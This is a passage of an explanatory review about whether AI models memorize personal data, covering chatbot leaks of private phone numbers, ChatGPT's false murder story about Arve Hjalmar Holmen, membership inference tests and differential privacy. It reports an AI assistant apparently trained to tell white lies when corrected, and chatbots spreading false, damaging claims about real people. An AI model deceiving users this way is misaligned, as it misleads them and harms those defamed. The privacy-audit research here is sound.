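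Outsiders can run these tests only on open models. The developers of the leading commercial systems do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot choose controls with confidence.

### A stranger's number on WhatsApp

In June 2025, a man in Britain asked Meta's AI assistant on WhatsApp for a train company's phone number, and it gave him a private individual's number, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025). Belanger (2025) identifies the company as TransPennine Express in *Meta AI says man's number is a company helpline*.

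If a model outputs a stranger's phone number, that alone is weak evidence that it memorized the number. A British mobile number is 07 followed by nine digits, so there are a billion possible numbers. If a tenth are in use, about one in ten of the numbers a model makes up will belong to somebody, even if it has memorized none.

The assistant's own account of where the number came from would not help much either. Belanger suggests that Meta may have trained it to tell white lies when users try to correct it about a number. It would be more useful to check whether the number appeared on a web page the model could have learned from, and whether the assistant gives it again when other people ask.

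A correct phone number for a named person is hard to explain by chance. Guo's *AI chatbots like Google Gemini are exposing people's real phone numbers* describes a doctoral student at the University of Washington who obtained a colleague's mobile number from Gemini. A random guess would be right about once in several billion attempts, or once in 10 million if the area code was known. But many chatbots now search the web while they answer, so Gemini may have found the number on a web page rather than recalled it from training. Telling the two apart would require asking the same model with search switched off.

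In a case from November 2026, Gemini and ChatGPT gave out a Spanish engineer's mobile number as the contact for several businesses, including pharmacies, according to Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (2026). He received at least eight misdirected calls or messages in three months.

Suppose the chatbots had invented 20 million Spanish mobile numbers at random during those months. There are about 200 million possible numbers, so each would have come up 0.1 times on average. The chance that at least one number would come up eight times is about 1 in 22,000, so purely random invention is a poor explanation.

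Explanations other than memorization remain. One web page may list the engineer's number under the wrong business, and both chatbots may have found that page. Models may also invent some numbers more often than others. If they favour certain digit patterns as filler, a man whose number fits the pattern could get many calls because of models that were never exposed to it, just as an ordinary-looking face matches many strangers. Asking the models for the contact details of businesses that don't exist, and counting how often his number comes up, would test this.

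### The story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen

When the Norwegian Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely told him that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third, and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. Davies (2025) reports for Euronews that the chatbot correctly gave the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. The European privacy rights group noyb filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority. According to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, OpenAI replied that the case concerned an earlier version of ChatGPT.

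Only the correct details could be recall of Holmen's own data. How likely that is depends partly on how often a model that knew only that the name was Norwegian would guess them correctly. Suppose it would give the right number and sex of the children once in 40 attempts and the right town once in 20. If the two are independent, it would get both right once in 800 attempts. That makes recall much more plausible, but many people ask chatbots about themselves. If 100,000 Norwegians had done so, about 125 would have found both details correct by chance, and those are the people a false story would alarm most.

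These numbers are illustrations. A model could also have known one detail and guessed the other. A person's home town often appears next to their name on public web pages, while the sex of their children appears less often. The model may have learned the town and made up a family that happened to fit.

A false statement can also come from real data about a person. ChatGPT once described a journalist who had spent years reporting from courts as a criminal, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. Presumably his name appeared near descriptions of crimes in many articles, and the model attached the crimes to him. The model probably would not have made the accusation without his articles, so it was not a random invention, even though it was false. No similar link has come to light for Holmen.

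Asking ChatGPT again cannot show where the false story came from. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre cites noyb as saying that the story stopped after an update, which noyb attributes to the chatbot now searching the web for people. Both noyb and Holmen worry that the model itself may still contain the story. In an earlier complaint about a wrong date of birth, heise online reports, OpenAI said it could block certain prompts but could not correct the data. A web search or a block changes what users see without necessarily changing what the model has learned.

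A fair test would use the old version without web search. OpenAI could ask it many times about Holmen and about several hundred other Norwegians with equally rare names, and count how often it got their home towns and children right. If it was always right about Holmen and rarely right about the others, recall would be the better explanation. If it gave him a different family each time, the original match was probably luck.

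## Would the model have produced the same person without that person's data?

OpenAI could settle the question about Holmen if it had a second version of the old ChatGPT, trained on the same data except for every page that mentions him. If that version got his home town and children right just as often, his data made no difference. No such version exists, and making one would mean repeating the whole training run. Researchers have done this with much smaller models, and they have also looked for tests that take less computation and don't need a second version.

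### Training with and without a record

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned the causal definition into a score for each training text. They adapted a formula that Vitaly Feldman had proposed for models that sort examples into classes:

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x in S] − E[M(A(S), x) | x not in S]

Here S is a random part of the training data, A(S) is the model trained on it, M is how well that model does on the text x, and E is the average over many such models. The researchers had each model guess every token of x from the tokens before it, and used the share of correct guesses as M.

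Deleting one text, retraining and comparing the two models would not reliably show that text's effect, because two training runs on the same data already differ by chance, usually by more than one text could account for. Every text would also need its own pair of models. The researchers instead trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents. Each document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300, so the same 400 models could be used to score every document. The score is the average share of a document's tokens guessed correctly by the models trained on it, minus the average share for the other models. If the 100 models guess 70% and the 300 guess 30%, the score is 0.4.

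A news report about a suspended Texas student scored 0.28. A stock-market notice scored only 0.036, because a model trained without it was still trained on many others with the same wording. Among texts with near duplicates, the score fell as the number of duplicates rose, with a correlation of −0.39. Extraction studies, by contrast, find that models reproduce repeated text most readily. The results are compatible because extraction studies measure what the model can reproduce, not what one copy adds, as this score does.

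The score can therefore mislead if the question is about a person. Suppose a woman's phone number is on six web pages and a tester scores each page separately. A random quarter of the data that leaves out one of these pages has a 76% chance of containing at least one of the other five. Most models trained without the page being scored would still have been trained on her number, so the score would be low even if every model could recite it. The tester would have to draw the subsets by person, so that each subset contains either all of her data or none of it, which requires finding all of it first.

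The main obstacle is cost. Three datasets required training 1,200 models, each with about 112 million parameters. The developer of a leading system would have to repeat its most expensive training run hundreds of times. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the method less practical than measures that need only the finished model.

According to *TRAP* (2026), a single pair of models gives an unbiased estimate if each record has an even chance of being in the training data. This means the errors cancel out over many pairs, but one pair can still be far off for one record. Two models could be enough to estimate how much a developer's training data leaks on average over thousands of people, but not to settle one woman's complaint. The second FaceKit generator, trained without 661 patients, has the same limitation.

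### Two models with no photographs in common

Researchers can train two face generators on different photographs and check whether they generate the same faces. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) did this with pairs of small diffusion models in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*. They trained the two models on separate sets of CelebA photographs, shrunk to 80 by 80 pixels, with no picture in common. They then compared the images the two models generated from the same random noise.

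| Photographs in each set | What the two models drew |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Near copies of photographs from their own sets |
| 1,000 | Faces similar to a training photograph, with some distortion |
| 100,000 | Nearly the same face, which resembled no photograph in either model's set |

When trained on 100,000 photographs, the models removed noise from unseen pictures as well as they did from their training pictures, so they were no longer memorizing the training pictures.

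The last row is direct evidence that a generator can produce a face that doesn't depend on any particular training photograph. Suppose the first model generates a face that looks like a woman in its training set, and the second model, which was not trained on her photographs, generates nearly the same face from the same noise. Her photographs were not necessary for that face, so the resemblance is coincidental under the causal definition, even though the first model was trained on them.

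The evidence is weaker for people than for photographs. CelebA contains several photographs of the same celebrities, and Kadkhodaie and colleagues removed only near-identical pictures and report no step to keep all of a person's photographs in one set. If each of a person's ten photographs is equally likely to go into either set, all ten end up in the same set only about once in 500 times. Both models may therefore have learned the same celebrity from different pictures. Dividing the collection by person, as the FaceKit researchers did, would remove this doubt.

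The two models also didn't always agree. From some starting noise, they began along the same path but ended with different faces. The researchers measured similarity by comparing pixels, which is a poor way to tell whether two small pictures show the same person. The models were also trained without captions, and captions make near copies more likely. A model that generates the same faces as the other model without a prompt might still generate a particular woman's face when given her name.

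Kadkhodaie and colleagues attribute the convergence to their networks' built-in preference for wave-like patterns that follow the contours in an image. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) presents further evidence for this in convolutional networks, the type they used, but reports that transformers do not appear to have the same preference. Two transformers may still converge, but this explanation gives no reason to expect them to need the same number of photographs as convolutional networks. Convergence also takes more photographs when the images are larger.

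A developer could use this design as a fairly cheap audit. The developer would train two generators on different people, start both from the same noise, and inspect the faces that differ. Some differences would not come from memorization, but a memorized face should nearly always be among them, because the other model would be unlikely to generate it without that person's data.

### Was this record in the training data?

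Outsiders usually have only the finished model, and most of them use membership inference. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) described the basic form in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, where they trained a second model to recognize how the first one's predictions differ between examples it trained on and examples it didn't. In a simpler version, an outsider measures the model's error on a record and concludes that the record was in the training data if the error is low enough.

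Testing whether a record was in the training data takes a few queries instead of hundreds of training runs, but the result is only reliable if the test has a low false positive rate (FPR), which is how often it flags a record that was not in the data. A model can have a low error on a record it wasn't trained on because the record is simple or resembles others that were in the data.

Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that the false positives of membership inference tests are concentrated among records that resemble training records. They imagine an auditor who uses such a test in court to show that a company unlawfully trained on sensitive data. The company could respond by measuring the test's error rate on similar records that were not in its training data. Rezaei and Liu conclude that the tests can identify a memorized group of similar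 records but not which of them the model trained on. For faces, a test that correctly flags a woman may also flag her sister, whose photos were not used in training.

### Why a false positive rate needs a second model

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that these tests cannot give convincing evidence against the developer of a large commercial model. The claimant has to show that the test result would be unlikely if the model had not trained on the record. The relevant false positive rate is:

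FPR = P(the test flags x | the model trained without x)

This probability is over models trained without x. To estimate it, the claimant would need to train such models, but the developer keeps the data and training method secret. Even with both, the training would cost too much.

Researchers usually estimate the test's false positive rate by measuring how often it flags other unseen records on the one model they have. Zhang, Das and colleagues give an example where this fails. Suppose half of the models trained without x have a low error on x anyway, and every model has a high error on all other unseen records. The test never flags the other records, so its measured false positive rate is 0, but the true rate for x is 50%.

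The other records may also differ from x in ways unrelated to training. Researchers often use texts published after the model's training cutoff. These texts mention newer events, so a model may predict them less well than x even if it never saw x. Cooper and colleagues' Wikipedia test has this weakness to some degree because it uses later entries as controls. Comparing texts from just before and just after the cutoff reduces the difference, but this only works for recent texts, and the developer may have collected that source long before the cutoff.

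An author could instead compare the published text with alternatives that were equally likely to be chosen. Zhang, Das and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling drew her hero's name at random and could just as well have drawn "Leo Osborne". A model that never trained on the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a far higher probability, because their publication added reviews and fan pages about him to the rest of the training data.

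If a developer removes an actress's autobiography from the training data but keeps the interviews she gave about it, the model will still predict passages from the book unusually well. A tester who concluded from this that the model trained on the book would be wrong, but the model could still have memorized the actress, since the interviews are also her data. A claimant therefore has to specify whether the claim is about one document or all the data about a person.

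### Evidence that needs no second model

Zhang, Das and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence that avoid the problem. One is a planted random record, as in the canary tests that measure exposure, such as a nine-digit number hidden in a web page. If the model never trained on the number, the chance that it ranks among the k most probable of |X| possible numbers is at most:

FPR ≤ k ÷ |X|

This holds for any model, without retraining, as long as the owner draws the number at random. The number must also not affect other pages, so it should be meaningless and hidden from readers.

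A woman could put such a number on her own website, but only before the developer collected the page. A positive result would show that the developer used the page, but not that the model can draw her face. A developer that strips hidden text from web pages would also remove the number.

Watermarking spreads the random signal through a whole text. The writer uses software that slightly favours words from a secret random list, and a model trained on enough of this text learns the same preference. Zhang, Das and colleagues cite work that detected the signal when 5% of the training text was watermarked. A large publisher might supply that share of a specialized model's training text, but no private person could do so for a model trained on the web.

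The third kind of evidence is verbatim reconstruction, in which the model reproduces a long, unpredictable text. If |P| is the number of prompts tried and |U| is the number of plausible outputs, all about equally likely, then roughly:

FPR ≲ |P| ÷ |U|

A claimant who tries 1,000 prompts has about a one-in-a-million chance of obtaining a particular nine-digit number by luck, if every number is equally plausible. But if the prompt contains a fax number that differs from it only in the last digit, as some did in Luo and colleagues' study, there are about ten plausible outputs and a match proves very little.

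### How well do the strongest tests work?

A weak test result could mean that training left no trace or that the test was poor. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, addressed this by training more than 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters on random halves of web text collections. For each document, they could compare the target model with reference models trained with and without that document. This is the design used to measure counterfactual memorization, but few attackers would have the resources to train that many models.

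When the models were trained in the usual way, with one pass through a large dataset, the attack's AUC was between 0.55 and 0.70. Of the 1,000 documents that the attack rated most likely to be in one model's training data, 287 were not in it. Half of all the candidate documents were in the data, so guessing would have been wrong about 500 times. If only 1 in 500 candidates had been in the data, about 99.5% of the documents rated this highly would not have been in it.

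Hayes and colleagues also tested whether the model could reproduce the 713 documents that the attack had correctly identified. They gave it the first 50 tokens of each and computed the probability that it would write the next 50. Even the easiest document would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. An attack can detect that a model was trained on a document that the model would practically never output, so a positive membership test is weak evidence that a model will output a person's data.

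In the best experiment on a single document's effect, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, October 2026) reran the last part of the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters. This stage processes 50 billion tokens, against 4 trillion in the main stage, so repeating it takes relatively little compute. They prepared 7,814 pairs of similar documents and inserted one from each pair, chosen by coin flip, into the training data. For comparison, they used the developer's own model, trained on the same data in the same order but without the inserted documents.

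In the 4,832 pairs of documents that the model had not seen before and that appeared once, the inserted document gained more probability than its partner 85% of the time. But documents varied so much that this effect rarely identified any one of them. Even with the ideal comparison model, the AUC was 0.767, and the basic test detected 3.8% of inserted documents at an FPR of 1%. With the expected share of false accusations limited to 5%, this test identified no inserted documents, even in pools where half the documents were inserted.

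Repetition made detection much easier. The table shows the results for scientific papers inserted several times. The last column applies if 1 in 500 documents checked was in the training data.

| Copies inserted | Caught at an FPR of 1% | Flagged documents that were really inserted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | about 1% |
| 2 | 14% | about 3% |
| 4 | 41% | about 8% |
| 8 | 79% | about 13% |

With only about 100 pairs for each number of copies, one or two documents set the threshold, so these figures are rough.

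Papers that Banaei and colleagues had not inserted also became more probable, because the model had trained on similar papers. This increase was nearly twice the extra gain from inserting a paper once. A tester who compared the model with one trained on fewer scientific papers, without unseen papers as a control, would mistake the larger effect for evidence of membership. Similarly, a model trained on many biographies of Norwegian footballers would become better at predicting the biography of a footballer who was not in its training data.

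Collections are far easier to detect than single documents. With an ideal comparison model, 13 matched pairs were enough to give an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the inserted documents, at a false positive rate of 5%. A comparison model trained with the same recipe in a different random order needed 14 pairs, while the public version of the model from before the final stage needed 87. Testing a collection could help someone with many pages about them, but they would need comparable pages that the developer did not use, and a close comparison model.

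An outsider can train a valid comparison model for an open model with a public training recipe, which partly answers the objection from Zhang, Das and colleagues. The objection still applies to closed systems such as ChatGPT or Gemini.

Without a comparison model, the tests do little better than guessing. The best one that Banaei and colleagues tried had an AUC of 0.566. The eight tests that Luo and colleagues ran had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.60. These may overstate how well the tests work, because they replaced any AUC below 0.5 with 1 minus that AUC, so a useless test would usually score slightly better than chance.

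Models fine-tuned on a small dataset reveal more about which texts they were trained on. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.826 across six datasets, and on one of them the attack identified 19.8% of the training texts at a false positive rate of 1%. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its patients' letters therefore has more reason to worry about such tests than a company that trains on the web.

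### Differential privacy as a ceiling

All of these tests try to measure the effect of a person's data after training. Differential privacy limits the effect in advance. Developers usually achieve it by capping how much any one person's data can change the model at each training step and adding random noise. If D is the training data, D₋ₚ is the same data without anything of person p, and O is any set of possible results, the guarantee is:

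P(result in O, training on D) ≤ e^ε × P(result in O, training on D₋ₚ)

The limit also holds with D and D₋ₚ swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. The version used in practice adds a small allowance, δ, for rare results that exceed the limit.

The guarantee caps the likelihood ratio between "the model trained on her data" and "it did not" at e^ε, for any model output and any test. The table shows the highest probability an auditor could assign to the model having trained on her data, starting from two different prior probabilities and ignoring δ.

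| ε | Highest likelihood ratio | Starting from 1 in 1,000 | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% | 73% |
| 4 | 55 | 5.2% | 98% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 75% | 99.97% |

At ε = 1, no output can be more than weak evidence that a person's data was used in training. At ε = 8, the guarantee permits a test that catches practically every training record at an FPR of 1%. Real tests catch far fewer, even on models without any protection, as Banaei and colleagues' 3.8% shows. The guarantee covers the worst case, including an unusual record that a model would memorize easily, while most experiments report averages over ordinary records.

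An attack's measured success can also show that a claimed privacy guarantee is false. If an attack identifies 20% of the training records at a false positive rate of 1%, the likelihood ratio is 20, so ε must be at least about 3. Zhang, Das and colleagues accept this use of membership tests because an auditor who controls the training data can train models with and without a record and measure the false positive rate properly.

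Many differential privacy guarantees cover one record, but a person may have many. If ε is 1 for each photograph, 20 photographs of one woman can change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e²⁰, or about 485 million, which is no protection in practice. To protect her, the developer has to group all her pictures, including uncaptioned ones and those that other people uploaded. Finding them may require running face recognition on the whole collection, which produces false matches.

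Protection also reduces image quality. Webster and colleagues wrote in 2021 that published attempts to train face generators with differential privacy had not reached a satisfactory balance between privacy and quality.

Even a strong differential privacy guarantee does not prevent chance lookalikes. Suppose a generator trained without a particular woman's photographs would draw a face like hers once in a million pictures. Training on her photographs could raise that rate to at most about one in 370,000 with ε = 1, or one in 335 with ε = 8. If a company published 10 million pictures, an average of 10 would look like her without her data, and up to about 27 with it at ε = 1.

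A generator trained without her data would almost never produce a near copy of her photograph, and the guarantee lets her data raise that probability only by a small multiple. An auditor who finds such a copy in the output of a generator with ε = 1 should therefore suspect that the photograph wasn't properly protected, perhaps because the developer counted its duplicates as different people or made a mistake in the software.
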